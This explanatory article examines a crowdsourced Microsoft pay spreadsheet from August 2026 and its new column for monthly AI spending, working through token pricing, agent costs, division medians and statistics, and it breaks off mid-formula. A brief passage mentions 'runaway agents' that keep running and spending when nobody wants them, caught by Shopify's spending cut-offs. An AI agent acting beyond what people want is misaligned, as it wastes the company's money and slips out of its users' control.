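# The Microsoft Pay Spreadsheet of August 2026 and Its Column for Monthly AI Spending

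## The spreadsheet and what was reported from it

In August 2026 Business Insider, an American news site, obtained a spreadsheet in which Microsoft employees had anonymously recorded their pay. It held nearly 600 entries, all from staff in the United States. Microsoft had 223,000 employees on 30 June 2026. The spreadsheet had columns for salary, raise, bonus and stock, and a new one that year, "AI $ Usage Per Month", in which about 350 people had entered a figure. The median was about $300 for 28 days, and the highest was $28,000.

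These numbers are Business Insider's, as other outlets relayed them. The fullest summary is Eastmoney's *微软员工自曝AI账单* (2026), a Chinese wire story of 25 August. InternetUA's *Працівник Microsoft витратив 28 тисяч доларів на використання ШІ за місяць* (2026), published in Ukrainian a day later, gives the same figures and also credits Business Insider. TechRadar's *Microsoft cracks down on employee AI use after one worker spent $28,000* credits a site named Gadget Review, but Landymore (2026), in *Microsoft Tokenmaxxing King Spent $28,000 on AI in a Single Month*, traces Gadget Review's account to Business Insider. The many headlines therefore all rely on one copy of one spreadsheet, and their agreement does not independently confirm the figures.

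The median entry was about $300, meaning that half of the 350 people entered less and half entered more. The $28,000 entry barely affects the median, but it adds $80 to the mean. The person who entered it worked in Customer and Partner Solutions. TechRadar took the figure to be "either an extreme or a mistake", and no published account establishes which.

Some reports claim more than the figures support. Landymore writes of a "company-wide median", though the 350 people were self-selected and make up about 0.16% of the workforce. TechRadar says some workers spend $10,000 to $28,000 "every month", but each entry covers a single 28-day window. The Ynetnews headline *$28,000 per employee in 28 days* presents one person's entry as the rate for every employee, although the article itself describes it as one extreme case.

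### Tokens, agents, divisions, levels and rewards

AI developers commonly charge for their models by the token, a piece of text, often part of a word, that a model reads or writes. A short question to a chatbot uses few tokens. An agent, an AI model that works through a task in many steps with tools, consumes tokens at each step, so a single request to it can cost many times as much as a chatbot question. Fortune (2026) cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that agents could multiply the world's token consumption 24-fold by 2030, and notes that a company's total bill may rise sharply even as tokens get cheaper.

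AI spend here means the dollar value of the AI use attributed to one employee. The company pays for that use, including the $28,000. Several outlets write that employees "spent" or "burned" the money, which can give the false impression that they paid for AI out of their own salaries.

The divisions named in coverage of the sheet are large organisations within Microsoft, including CoreAI, Security, Microsoft AI, Cloud and AI, Azure, Experiences and Devices, Xbox, and Customer and Partner Solutions. Employees also gave their level, Microsoft's numbered grade for a job, which sets the range of base pay. According to TechRepublic's *Microsoft’s Top Engineers Earn Salaries of Over $400,000*, entry-level engineers sit at levels 57 to 59, senior engineers start at 63, principal engineers at 65 and partners at 68, with "distinguished" engineers at 70. TNW's *Microsoft employees built their own pay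 spreadsheet, and it shows two companies* explains that the system is meant to make a level 65 in one organisation comparable to a level 65 in another. Comparing two people's pay or AI spending requires knowing their levels and divisions.

"Rewards" means the yearly decisions on raises, cash bonuses, stock awards and promotions. The term does not cover everything a Microsoft employee may receive. Microsoft's benefits page, *Stock Awards & ESPP*, separates annual stock awards from the grants new employees get on joining, and TNW describes another kind of grant, made outside the yearly review to keep someone a competitor might approach. Neither of these grants reflects an assessment of the past year's work as a bonus or raise does.

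### Pay sheets at Microsoft since 2019

The custom came to public notice in 2019. By the time OneZero, a technology publication on Medium, wrote about it, close to 400 of Microsoft's 144,000 employees had entered their pay in a Google spreadsheet through a private Facebook group called Young Microsoft FTE (for "full-time employee"). Anderson notes in *Leaked spreadsheet shows salary info shared by some Microsoft employees* that the spreadsheet had graphs of raises, bonuses and stock but none of pay by gender. According to Dice's *Microsoft Software Engineers Reveal Their Salaries* (2019), the typical respondent was a level 62 software engineer with three years at the company, earning $150,000 in salary, $20,000 in bonus and $15,000 in stock, for a total of $185,000. Dice compared this with the level 62 average of $182,158 on a public site that collects pay data across the technology industry,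 and found the two sources "somewhat off" from each other, though not wildly. This is mild reassurance that people were entering honest numbers, but both sources depend on volunteers, so they could share a bias.

The next year's sheet had 310 entries by the end of August. Slashdot's *Leaked Salary Spreadsheet Reveals Microsoft Employee Earnings for a Second Year* (2020) quotes OneZero's description of the exchange as an "annual tradition". Employees submitted their data through a Google Form, where its creators wrote that "you should share it so your coworkers can determine if they're being underpaid". They added that the law protects such sharing but that people should still be careful. They also added two questions, on whether the respondent was a person of colour and whether the respondent felt marginalised, or at risk of it, because of gender or gender identity. In September, Dice reported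 that most respondents worked at the headquarters in Redmond, near Seattle, and that they tended to be younger staff. Only 11 of the 310 were at level 64, too few for an average at that level to mean much.

A larger spreadsheet grew out of a dispute that began in May 2021, according to *Microsoft Gender Discrimination and Unequal Pay Lawsuit Investigation*, by Gibbs Mura. Gibbs Mura is a law firm seeking clients with such complaints, which is a reason to rely on it for little beyond the date. A woman in an internal group named Technical Women at Microsoft asked other women whether they thought their pay matched that of male colleagues. Dozens of women joined the email thread, and more than 1,200 employees then entered their salaries in the spreadsheet. An earlier Business Insider article describes breakdowns of promotions by gender, race and ethnicity, and of pay by location. More than 600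 of the people in the spreadsheet identified themselves as engineers.

For 2024, Benzinga's *Microsoft's New AI Org Engineers Get Paid The Highest* reports over 500 submissions from US staff. The 2025 sheet passed 850, according to both HRKatha's *Microsoft pay data surfaces*, published on 21 August 2025, and Windows Report's *Microsoft Employee Salaries Leak, Revealing Wide Pay Gaps Across Levels and Teams*. Windows Report lists base pay, cash bonus and stock award for each level and team, but nothing about AI use. The 2026 sheet had nearly 600 entries when it leaked, according to Eastmoney, and later contributors may have raised that number. In the years with an available headcount (2019, 2020, 2025 and 2026), the sheets covered between 0.2% and 0.4% of Microsoft's workforce. The 2026 percentage understates participation a little, because the contributors all worked in the United States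 while the headcount of 223,000 is worldwide.

Employees have shared their pay this way since 2019, but they most likely start a new spreadsheet each time. TechRadar and Ynetnews both write of a spreadsheet that gained a column during 2026, which sounds like a single file kept up for years. The entry counts make that very unlikely, because they fell from about 400 to 310 and from more than 850 to nearly 600, and a running list would shrink only if somebody deleted rows. OneZero also wrote of "this year's spreadsheet" and "each year's survey" in 2020, and Eastmoney contrasts the 2026 sheet with those of earlier years. The 2021 spreadsheet had its own origin in the email thread. Whether the same people organise the spreadsheet every year is unclear.

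### Why the sheets appear in August

Microsoft's pay calendar explains the timing, because in August employees have just learned their new pay and don't know how it compares. The company's financial year ends on 30 June. Managers typically tell staff their yearly review results in August, and the new pay takes effect in September (Royle 2023, *Leaked Microsoft memo tells managers not to use budget cuts*). In 2024, according to Benzinga, most employees had learned their new pay in the same month that the sheet reached the press.

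The company's own channels do little to answer that. Microsoft's internal Total Rewards Portal presents pay and benefits "on an individual level", so each employee sees the value of their own package. Talking to a manager may not help much either. In 2023, after chief executive Satya Nadella had announced salary freezes and a smaller bonus budget, the memo that Royle reports told managers not to blame the budget cuts for a missing raise, but to "reinforce that every year offers unique opportunity for impact". An employee who got no raise would not have learned from such a meeting whether colleagues had done any better.

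TNW links the 2026 sheet to Microsoft's decision to drop the question about pay from its internal staff survey, and argues that crowdsourced pay data tends to appear when employees stop trusting the official channels. Distrust may well have motivated some contributors. But employees were already filling in such sheets in 2019 and 2020, and the yearly round of pay decisions would be enough to produce one in 2026 without any new grievance.

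### What "leaked" means for data that people volunteered

When the 2024 sheet made the news, a reader on the technology forum Slashdot asked how data could leak if employees had shared it voluntarily. Another reader in the discussion, under the story *Microsoft Engineers' Pay Data Leaked, Reveals Compensation Details*, replied with a quote from Business Insider's report. According to the report, employees share the information anonymously with each other to promote pay transparency, and the sheets are not official Microsoft documents.

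The leak was the spreadsheet's passage from colleagues to the press, so nobody needed to break into a personnel system. Anderson recounts that in 2019 a former employee gave OneZero access to the document and a current employee confirmed that it was authentic. The outlets that relayed the 2026 findings do not describe how Business Insider got its copy.

The word "database" lends the numbers an authority they lack. People Matters' *Internal Microsoft compensation data leaked, offering rare look into employee pay* opens with a "leaked internal compensation database", which a reader could easily take for a payroll file, but later relays Business Insider's warning that the spreadsheet is not Microsoft's official database. Unlike a payroll file, which would cover everybody and record what the company actually paid, the spreadsheet contains only what some people chose to enter. The entries are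 anonymous, so an outsider cannot ask the people who made them about possible errors, such as a misplaced decimal point. TNW points out that people with unusually good or bad results also have more reason to take part than people in the middle. These limits don't make the entries false. Probably the best argument for taking the figures seriously is that an employee who wants to help colleagues spot underpayment gains nothing by lying to them.

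### An AI column in a pay document

The new column records what an employee's AI use at work costs Microsoft, unlike the salary, raise, bonus and stock columns, which record what the employee receives. Contributors copied the figure by hand from an internal tool that tracks each person's AI use. A Microsoft spokesperson described the tool as still in early testing. Although the column heading includes the word "month", the reported figures cover 28 days, and a year has about 13 such periods.

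Roughly 250 of the people who entered their pay left the AI column blank, which doesn't mean they spent nothing. Some may not have had the tool, or may have filled in their row without looking the number up. Others perhaps hardly used AI and saw nothing to report. If light users were more likely to leave the cell empty, the $300 median is too high for the whole group of 600, by an unknown amount.

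One possible reason to include AI spending in a pay spreadsheet is that AI use is a mark of status. TNW's *Microsoft staff are burning a median $300 a month on AI* (2026) reports that employees "have started comparing their AI bills the way they compare their salaries". There is precedent at other companies. A Meta employee built a leaderboard of colleagues' AI use called "Claudeonomics", after Anthropic's model Claude, according to Fortune. Amazon ranked staff by AI use on internal leaderboards before shutting them off, according to Landymore. Such comparisons led to tokenmaxxing, the practice of using as many tokens as possible, often to look good on a ranking. Ynetnews also connects the Microsoft figures with employees who use tokens to raise their standing on internal dashboards.

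The spreadsheet's anonymity counts against this reading, because no colleague can tell who entered $16,000 and admire them for it. Employees could still use the column to find out privately whether their own use is high or low. They may have wanted to know in order to protect themselves, since Microsoft's management had begun to watch the cost of AI by that August.

The neighbouring columns suggest that staff had another motive, to check whether AI use led to higher pay. Microsoft had spent two years pressing its teams to bring AI into every task, and *28 000 dollars d'IA en 28 jours* (Bada, 2026) treats the spreadsheet as the counterpart to that campaign. Employees who had gone along with it might fairly wonder whether heavy users got better bonuses. Each row lists both AI spending and bonus, so anyone who opens the sheet can compare them, as Business Insider did with its copy. Employees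 had a similar reason for expanding earlier sheets, because they suspected that pay depended on something besides the work. The organisers added questions about race and gender in 2020, and employees recorded demographics alongside salaries in 2021.

That is an inference from the layout and the history. The outlets that relayed Business Insider's findings do not name the person who added the column or report any reason from the sheet's organisers. Whoever added it may simply have been curious about a number that Microsoft had only recently begun to show its staff.

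## How AI use is turned into a dollar figure

Microsoft has not published the calculation behind the amounts that employees copied into the AI column. Its subsidiary GitHub publishes one for GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant that Microsoft's own engineers use. According to GitHub's *How model pricing works*, the cost of an interaction depends on the model and on the number of tokens it reads, reuses and writes. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models Copilot offers, charge by the same categories. The amounts in the column very probably come from a similar calculation, whatever prices Microsoft uses.

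### From one request to a 28-day total

Suppose an engineer asks Copilot why a test fails. Along with the question, Copilot sends the model standing instructions, the conversation so far and the relevant files, say 30,000 tokens altogether. The model keeps no memory between requests, so Copilot has to send all of this every time. The provider can save work, though, by storing the results of processing a text in a cache and reusing them when the same text is sent again.

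If 24,000 of the 30,000 tokens were already in the previous request, the provider reads them from the cache at a tenth of the normal input price. It processes the other 6,000 and stores them for next time. Both OpenAI and Anthropic charge a quarter more for these tokens than for ordinary input. The model then writes a 1,000-token answer. Output costs the most, at five or six times the input price.

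GPT-5.6 Sol is the largest model in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 series, and Microsoft made it a default for internal work in August 2026. At the list price for most of that month, the cached tokens in this request cost 1.2 cents, the new ones 3.75 cents and the answer 3 cents, or just under 8 cents in total. As a formula:

Cost of a request = (N × input price + W × cache-write price + C × cached-input price + O × output price) ÷ 1,000,000

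N is the number of new input tokens that the provider does not store, W is the number of new input tokens that it stores, C is the number of tokens it reads from the cache, and O is the number of tokens the model writes. All prices are per million tokens. An employee's AI spend is the sum of these costs over every request attributed to that person in the 28-day window. Some tools add a separate charge. OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-5.6 Sol* mentions a fee per call for tools such as web search.

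These were the list prices of five options in August 2026, in dollars per million tokens:

| Model | Input | Cache write | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, until 20 August | 5.00 | 6.25 | 0.50 | 30.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, from 21 August | 4.00 | 5.00 | 0.40 | 20.00 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 5.00 | 6.25 | 0.50 | 25.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.00 | 2.50 | 0.20 | 10.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 1.20 |

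Sol has two rows because OpenAI cut its price during the month. Willison (2026) quotes the launch prices from OpenAI's June announcement, and AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces reduced pricing for OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) dates the cut to 21 August. Chinese media were reporting the spreadsheet's contents by 25 August, so a 28-day window in it could include at most five days at the lower price. The older price therefore suits the spreadsheet better, and the calculations below use it unless otherwise noted.

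Two employees who put the same amount of text through different models could report very different sums. Luna, the smallest of the GPT-5.6 models, cost a twenty-fifth as much as Sol for input and output after OpenAI cut Luna's price on 30 July. Anthropic's Opus 5 cost about the same as Sol. Sonnet 5 cost well under half as much, at an introductory price that Anthropic made permanent on 10 August.

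### Why an agent costs more than a question

A short question with 2,000 tokens of input and a 500-token answer costs 2.5 cents on Sol. An agent with a small programming job to do is another matter. Say it starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions, tool descriptions and code. At each step it writes 500 tokens, perhaps a command to run the tests, and the tool returns 2,500 tokens of results. These 3,000 tokens join the context, meaning the text the model has to take into account, and the agent resends all of it at the next step. With a starting context of B tokens, g new tokens per step and n steps, the total input is

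n × B + g × n × (n − 1) ÷ 2

For 40 steps this gives 800,000 + 2,340,000, or 3.14 million input tokens. Almost all of this input is text that the model has already processed, since the context never holds more than 137,000 tokens. The agent writes only 20,000 tokens.

Without a cache, the job would cost $16.30. With one, the provider charges the cache-write price once for each of the 137,000 tokens, for a total of $0.86. Reading roughly 3 million tokens back from the cache costs $1.50, and the output costs $0.60. The total of $2.96 is about 118 times the cost of the short question.

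The bill also grows faster than the number of steps, because each step resends everything before it. An 80-step version of the same job costs $8.22, nearly three times as much. At step 86, the context would pass 272,000 tokens. Past that point, OpenAI charges twice the input price and 1.5 times the output price for the whole request.

Pauses can be expensive too. OpenAI keeps a cache for at least 30 minutes, according to the announcement Willison quotes. If an engineer goes to lunch after the fortieth step and the cache lapses, storing the agent's context again costs 86 cents, compared with 7 cents to read it from the cache. The engineer might notice the difference only in the monthly total.

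Retries add steps when each step already costs the most. If the tests fail at step 40, the agent continues with 137,000 tokens of context, some of it a record of failed attempts. One person can also run several agents at once, so that person's typing or reading speed need not limit spending. Ten of the 40-step jobs cost about $30 whether they run one after another or at the same time.

An agent may keep running when nobody wants it to. Farhan Thawar, head of engineering at the e-commerce company Shopify, told *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, that Shopify can cut off a person's access when their spending jumps within a day. The company has caught "runaway agents" and found faults in its own systems this way.

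On paid plans, GitHub does not charge by the token for code completion, in which Copilot suggests the next few words or lines as a programmer types. An engineer who relies on completions all day could have a Copilot bill of nearly zero, while a colleague could run up several dollars in one long agent session.

The step sizes in this example are invented, but the result is realistic. In documentation from later in 2026, GitHub estimates that the tokens for a Copilot review of a proposed code change cost an average of $0.25 at the lowest effort setting, $1.50 at the middle one and $10 at the highest. A single review at the highest setting can cost up to $25.

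The pricing of a later model, Opus 5.5, also gives some support for the heavy share of cached tokens. Anthropic set its list price 20% below that of Opus 5, but estimated that typical workloads would cost 40% less. Much of the extra saving probably comes from cached input, whose price fell by 60%. The 40-step job would cost 41% less on Opus 5.5, close to Anthropic's estimate. The match may be partly luck, since the estimate could also allow for the newer model using fewer tokens.

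### GitHub Copilot's change of billing in 2026

Until June 2026, GitHub's customers saw little of this in their bills. GitHub counted "premium requests", and a request cost the same however long the model worked on it. When announcing the change, GitHub (2026) conceded that a quick chat question and a coding session of several hours could cost a user the same. GitHub had absorbed much of the difference, and called the arrangement "no longer sustainable" now that agents were becoming the normal way to use the product.

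GitHub announced the new system on 27 April, according to *GitHub Copilot to Move to Usage-Based Pricing in June* (Foley, 2026), and it took effect on 1 June. Each plan comes with a monthly allowance of AI credits worth one cent each. Copilot converts the tokens in an interaction into dollars at the model's published price and deducts that amount in credits. The short question above would use 2.5 credits, and the 40-step job would use 296. On a small model, the question would use a fraction of a credit, and GitHub gives the same estimate for a quick chat with a lightweight model in its guide for individual users.

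The subscription prices stayed the same. A seat on the Enterprise plan, for large organisations, costs $39 a month and includes $39 of credits. GitHub raised the credits to $70 for June, July and August to ease the transition. Even $70 would cover only about 23 of the 40-step jobs. Companies can pool their employees' credits, so heavy users can use what light users don't. Once the pool is empty, a company can pay for more at the published rates or stop further use. It can also set a budget for the whole enterprise, a cost centre or an individual user.

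To enforce a budget for one user, GitHub has to keep a running dollar total for that user, which is the kind of number employees entered in the Microsoft spreadsheet in August. The spreadsheet leaked less than three months after token billing began. Microsoft may well have taken the individual figures from GitHub's billing system, though no outlet has reported that it did.

### What $300, $975 and $28,000 would buy

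The formula can also convert a sum of money into a number of tokens if one assumes a mix of token types. This example assumes that 90% of tokens are cached input, 8% are new input that the provider stores, and 2% are output. The cached share is slightly lower than in the 40-step job, to leave room for ordinary questions. On Sol, a million tokens in this mix cost 0.90 × $0.50 + 0.08 × $6.25 + 0.02 × $30 = $1.55.

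The table applies the mix to three figures from the spreadsheet: the overall median of $300, the CoreAI median of $975, and the highest entry of $28,000. CoreAI is the division that builds Microsoft's AI platform and tools.

| Model | Cost per million tokens | $300 | $975 | $28,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, until 20 August | $1.55 | 194 million | 629 million | 18.1 billion |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, from 21 August | $1.16 | 259 million | 841 million | 24.1 billion |
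| Claude Opus 5 | $1.45 | 207 million | 672 million | 19.3 billion |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $0.58 | 517 million | 1.7 billion | 48.3 billion |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.062 | 4.8 billion | 15.7 billion | 452 billion |

The assumed mix has a large effect. Without caching, $300 would buy only 55 million tokens on Sol. In the mix of the 40-step job, it would buy about 320 million. Anyone who sees only the dollar figure can't tell which is closer to the truth, so the table is useful for little more than order-of-magnitude estimates.

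Of the 194 million tokens that $300 buys on Sol, about 174 million are text that the model rereads from the cache, and fewer than 4 million are text that it writes. A large total mostly means that an agent took many steps with a long context, so it is a poor measure of how much work got done.

A 28-day window usually has 20 working days, so the three sums come to about $15, $49 and $1,400 a day. Fifteen dollars would pay for 600 of the short questions, and hardly anyone asks a chatbot that many in a day. It would also pay for five of the 40-step agent jobs, a normal day for a programmer who uses agents. Someone who reported the median amount was probably running agents or repeatedly sending the model very long documents. A daily budget of $49 would pay for 16 or 17 agent jobs.

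The $1,400 would pay for about 473 such jobs a day. If each took ten minutes (a guess), ten agents would have to work side by side through an eight-hour day, or about three around the clock. That is a lot, but one person can set it up. Using 18.1 billion tokens in 20 eight-hour days takes about 1.9 million tokens a minute, well within the 40 million that OpenAI allows customers in its highest standard tier. ITPro's *Microsoft has joined the growing list of companies cracking down on ‘tokenmaxxing’* cites a report that some OpenAI researchers use more than $7,000 worth of tokens in a day, five times the Microsoft employee's rate. So the $28,000 could be a genuine figure rather than a typing error, though this doesn't establish that it is, or that whoever entered it meant to use that much.

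### What the internal tool counts

Microsoft's tracking tool is still an early test, and outlets have reported few details about it. Some indirect information comes from an internal guide to using Copilot, which the technology news site 404 Media quoted in August. According to ITPro, Microsoft wrote in the guide that many engineers use between hundreds and a few thousand dollars' worth of tokens a month. Microsoft declined to tell ITPro whether 404 Media's report was accurate.

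If the quotation is right, it gives the spreadsheet useful but weak support. The spreadsheet relies on a few hundred volunteers, while Microsoft used its own data for the guide and arrived at similar amounts. The spreadsheet's median of $300 is at the low end of the guide's range, as one might expect when some contributors are not engineers. The support is weak because "many engineers" could mean half of them or a tenth.

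The dollar figures may also come from older records. Gergely reports that Microsoft has had an internal dashboard of its heaviest token users since January 2026, and quotes a Microsoft engineer who describes other dashboards that track token use and the share of code written by AI. It is unclear whether the new tool uses the same data.

None of the coverage lists the products that the tool counts. The tool might count only GitHub Copilot, or it might also include Microsoft 365 Copilot (the assistant in Word, Excel and other office programs) or requests that an employee's own software sends to a model on Azure. This makes comparisons between divisions risky. Sales staff probably work more in office programs than in a code editor, so a tool that left out Microsoft 365 Copilot would make them look like light users of AI. In a division that builds AI products, a tool that counted every request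 might record an automated test of a new product as one engineer's personal use.

Even within Copilot, an agent's work has to be charged to someone. Copilot's cloud agent works unsupervised on GitHub's servers. When it proposes a code change and Copilot then reviews it, GitHub charges the review to the change's human co-author, or to the organisation if it cannot bill that person. Reporters have not described Microsoft's rule, but if it is similar, part of an employee's total could come from work that an agent did while the employee was doing something else.

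The Microsoft column has one number per person and no breakdown. By contrast, according to Gergely, the software company Salesforce gives its engineers a small program that displays their spending and refreshes every 15 minutes. It had separate targets for two coding tools, Claude Code and Cursor, so engineers knew at least which products the spending was for.

### Who pays, and at what price

Some coverage presents the figures as employees' own expenses. The subheading of the Russian news item *Сотрудники Microsoft тратят на ИИ в среднем $300 в месяц* (Sostav.ru, 2026) refers to workers' "personal expenses" on AI tools. TNW writes that the median employee is spending ten times the $30 monthly price of a Microsoft 365 Copilot seat "on themselves".

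Microsoft pays for its employees' AI use, so both descriptions are wrong. TechRadar's *'Tokenmaxxing is not what we are optimizing for'* reports that the company set AI budgets for its divisions in July 2026, and a company has no reason to budget for what its staff buy with their own money. An employee who paid personally would see the amount on a card statement and not need an internal tool to look it up.

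TNW's comparison is also weak because a seat price is a flat subscription, while the $300 measures actual use. A customer who opens the program once a month pays the same as one who uses it all day. A fairer comparison would set the $300 against Microsoft's cost of serving a customer who uses AI as heavily as its own engineers do, but Microsoft does not publish that figure.

It is also unclear whether the $300 is calculated at list price or at Microsoft's own cost. List price seems more likely, at least for GitHub Copilot, because GitHub (2026) bills customers for GPT-5.6 "at provider list pricing" and its system therefore already holds a list-price figure for every interaction. TechRadar describes the column as AI consumption in "USD equivalent", which suggests a conversion from tokens to dollars rather than an invoiced amount, although TechRadar was summarising another outlet's account.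 However, a finance department that wants to control real costs has good reason to use internal ones. It could also give employees one figure and budget with another.

Most companies pay close to the published price for their tokens, but Microsoft may not. It runs OpenAI's models on its own machines and also buys access to them from OpenAI, according to IDM's *OpenAI Wins Back the Copilot Default*. Under the agreement the two companies amended in April 2026, Microsoft remains OpenAI's main cloud provider and OpenAI's products still come to Azure first, though OpenAI may now serve customers on any cloud. The price Microsoft pays per token under these terms is not public, and it could be far from the $5 and $30 per million that an outside developer paid for Sol in early August.

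Microsoft has also begun to use its own models, called MAI. Microsoft AI's *Hill-climbing MAI models for GitHub Copilot and Excel* describes a small model for Excel that can run on older chips as well as the newest ones, which "significantly lowers the cost of deployment for Microsoft". If the column uses list prices, $300 of Claude use and $300 of MAI use produce identical entries, but the Claude use probably costs Microsoft more because Anthropic is an outside supplier. Switching models could then change Microsoft's real costs without changing the entry by the same proportion.

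The size of the difference is hard to estimate. Gergely relays a calculation that the 60.2 trillion tokens Meta's employees used in 30 days would have cost $900 million at Anthropic's published prices, and guesses that the bill could still exceed $100 million after discounts. But $900 million works out at about $15 per million tokens, about ten times the $1.45 that Opus costs in the mix assumed above. With that mix, Meta's tokens would have cost about $87 million before any discount. One therefore needs to know how many of a company's tokens came from a cache before asking what discount it gets. The spreadsheet doesn't include that information, though Microsoft's tool presumably has it.

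List price is arguably the better measure of cost even at Microsoft, because the company sells AI computing to customers. If demand exceeds what its data centres can supply, every token an employee uses is one that it can't sell, and the $28,000 entry would be close to the revenue Microsoft gave up. If machines are idle, the same use would cost little more than electricity and whatever Microsoft owes the model's developer. The cost could differ between models and between hours of the day, so no single discount would convert the column into Microsoft's true costs. This seriously limits comparisons with pay, because a $150,000 salary costs the company at least that much, while $28,000 of AI use may cost it a good deal less than $28,000.

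## What employees in each division reported

TechRadar gives the fullest breakdown of the AI column, with medians for seven divisions and the highest entry for four of them. Each amount covers 28 days of spending.

| Division | Main work | Median | Highest entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreAI | AI platform and tools for developers | $975 | $16,000 |
| Security | Security products and services | $526 | $10,000 |
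| Microsoft AI | Microsoft's own AI models and consumer AI | $490 | not reported |
| Cloud and AI | Cloud computing and the software that runs on it | $325 | $15,000 |
| Experiences and Devices | Windows, Microsoft 365, Outlook, Teams, Surface | $250 | not reported |
| Azure | The cloud computing platform itself | $241 | not reported |
| Customer and Partner Solutions | Sales and support for customers and partner firms | $134 | $28,000 |
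| All contributors | | about $300 | $28,000 |

CoreAI's median is just over seven times that of Customer and Partner Solutions. The coverage gives no AI figures for Xbox, although Xbox appears in the pay columns, so the seven divisions may not account for all 350 people.

The division names in the table overlap. Azure is Microsoft's cloud platform and Cloud and AI is the wider organisation that runs it, so an Azure engineer could enter either. Contributors to an earlier edition of the sheet had the same choice. SightsIn Plus' *Crowdsourced spreadsheet reveals Microsoft salaries* relays Business Insider's analysis of nearly 300 software engineers in that edition. Engineers under "Cloud + AI" had an average base salary of $204,135, while the average for those under "Azure" was between $168,000 and $176,000. The gap is wide enough that different sorts of people were probably choosing the two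 names. Senior staff, for example, may think of themselves as belonging to the larger organisation. If the two groups in the 2026 sheet were merged, their median monthly AI spending would lie between $241 and $325.

### Why the medians differ

None of the outlets that relayed the figures explains the sevenfold gap. TechRadar and TNW note only that AI use varies by team. Any explanation is therefore an inference, though research on Microsoft's engineers supports parts of it.

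Spending probably differs between divisions mainly because some have a larger share of programmers, who are the most likely to run agents, and agents cost far more than chatbot questions. CoreAI consists largely of people who build software, while Customer and Partner Solutions is mostly a sales division.

A moderate difference in the mix of jobs could produce a large difference in medians, because a median can jump when the majority changes. Suppose everyone who runs agents spends $1,000 and everyone else spends $130. In a group of nine with five agent users, the median is $1,000. If a salesperson who doesn't run agents replaces one of the five, the median drops to $130, although the other eight people spend the same as before. Real spending varies more smoothly, so the drop would be smaller, but it could still be large.

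Unequal access to agents is a weaker explanation, at least for August. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026), a study by three Microsoft employees, covers tens of thousands of the company's engineers between January and April 2026. Microsoft had approved two agents that programmers run by typing commands, GitHub's Copilot CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code. Copilot CLI was open to engineers generally, but Microsoft gave broad access to Claude Code in only two large divisions, and elsewhere only to selected individuals.

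The study does not name the two divisions. Experiences and Devices was very likely one of them, because The State of AI reports that Microsoft opened Claude Code to that division's developers, project managers and designers in December 2025. The division's median of $250 is below the overall median, but it should be near the top of the table if early access to a popular agent explained the medians. By August, Microsoft had also cancelled most of its Claude Code licences and told engineers to use Copilot CLI instead, so engineers in different divisions had much the same tools.

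Coworkers' use of the same tools may matter more. Murphy-Hill and colleagues found that engineers mostly took up Copilot CLI when the people around them did. Engineers had 216% higher odds of trying the agent in a given week if more than a quarter of the coworkers under their manager's manager had used it recently than if none had. If the chance were 5% for an engineer with no recent users among those coworkers, it would be about 14% for one in the other group. Engineers whose direct manager used the agent had 82% higher odds of trying it.

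Engineers who had been submitting at least two code changes a week had 34% higher odds of trying Copilot CLI than those who had submitted none. Among those who tried it, the more active engineers also had 31% higher odds of using it on at least five of the first 14 days.

This study offers only suggestive evidence about the spreadsheet. Murphy-Hill and colleagues compared engineers within the same division, so their percentages do not measure differences between divisions. They also could not separate the influence of peers from the tendency of similar people to work together. Still, if colleagues influence each other, a division with many early users would pull further ahead of one with few, even if both had the same tools. The study counted days of use, not dollars spent, and an engineer who opens an agent daily for small jobs may spend less than one who gives it a huge job once a week.

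The choice of model can widen the gap further, because list prices differ so much. The head of AI at an American finance company with about 2,000 staff told Gergely that many developers there picked the most expensive models by default. The company had planned a strict limit of perhaps $100 per user, and people spent that much in three to five working days. At that pace they would spend $400 to $670 in a 28-day window, which is close to the medians of Microsoft's Security and Microsoft AI divisions. Some users were on track to spend thousands of dollars a month.

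Automated tests of new products may also raise CoreAI's figure, if the tracking tool counts them.

### The lowest median and the highest entry in one division

Customer and Partner Solutions has both the lowest median and the highest entry. The combination looks odd, but it is easy to produce. Imagine that nine people in the division entered these amounts:

$10, $40, $60, $90, $134, $200, $350, $900, $28,000

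The median is the fifth amount, $134. If the last person had entered $1,000 instead of $28,000, the mean would fall from $3,309 to $309, but the median would still be $134 because four amounts would still be above it and four below. The median and the maximum therefore put little limit on each other.

The person who entered $28,000 may not have a typical sales job. The division also employs engineers who build demonstrations and help customers set up Microsoft's products. One of them could run agents the way a programmer in CoreAI would, even though most colleagues in the division hardly use them.

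Reported spending also varies widely within the other divisions. The highest entry is 16 times the median in CoreAI, 19 times in Security, 46 times in Cloud and AI, and 209 times in Customer and Partner Solutions. Landymore notes that some employees entered only tens of dollars while others, sometimes in the same department, entered more than $10,000. Knowing that someone works in Security or Azure therefore gives only a vague idea of what they spend on AI.

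### The median and the mean

A few large entries can raise a mean a lot. The highest entries in the table add up to $69,000 across the four divisions, which contributes $197 to the mean for everyone who filled in the column. The $28,000 entry accounts for $80 of that.

These amounts set a lower limit for the mean. With a median of $300, half of the contributors, or 175 people, entered at least $300. Four of those are the people with the reported maxima. If the other 171 had entered exactly $300 and everyone in the lower half had entered zero, the mean would be

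(171 × $300 + $69,000) ÷ 350 = $344

The real mean is surely higher, since real entries would not follow such a neat pattern, but how much higher depends on amounts that no outlet has published. If the 171 people averaged $600 and the lower half averaged $100, the mean would be $540. If the 171 averaged $1,500, the mean would be $980. Both cases fit the overall median and the four maxima, so nobody can compute the true mean from the published figures.

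The division medians are not enough to calculate average spending across all contributors. Their simple average is $420, but that gives a tiny division the same weight as a huge one and doesn't reflect how far heavy users' spending exceeds the median. HRKatha writes that some departments "showed much higher averages" and then lists their medians. A reader who mistook CoreAI's median of $975 for a mean would probably underestimate the total spending of the division's contributors by a wide margin.

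One extra assumption allows a rough estimate. AI spend is the product of several quantities, among them the price of the model, the length of the context, the number of steps and the number of jobs. Amounts that arise by multiplication often follow a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the values form a bell curve. The mean of such a distribution is

mean = median × e^(σ² ÷ 2)

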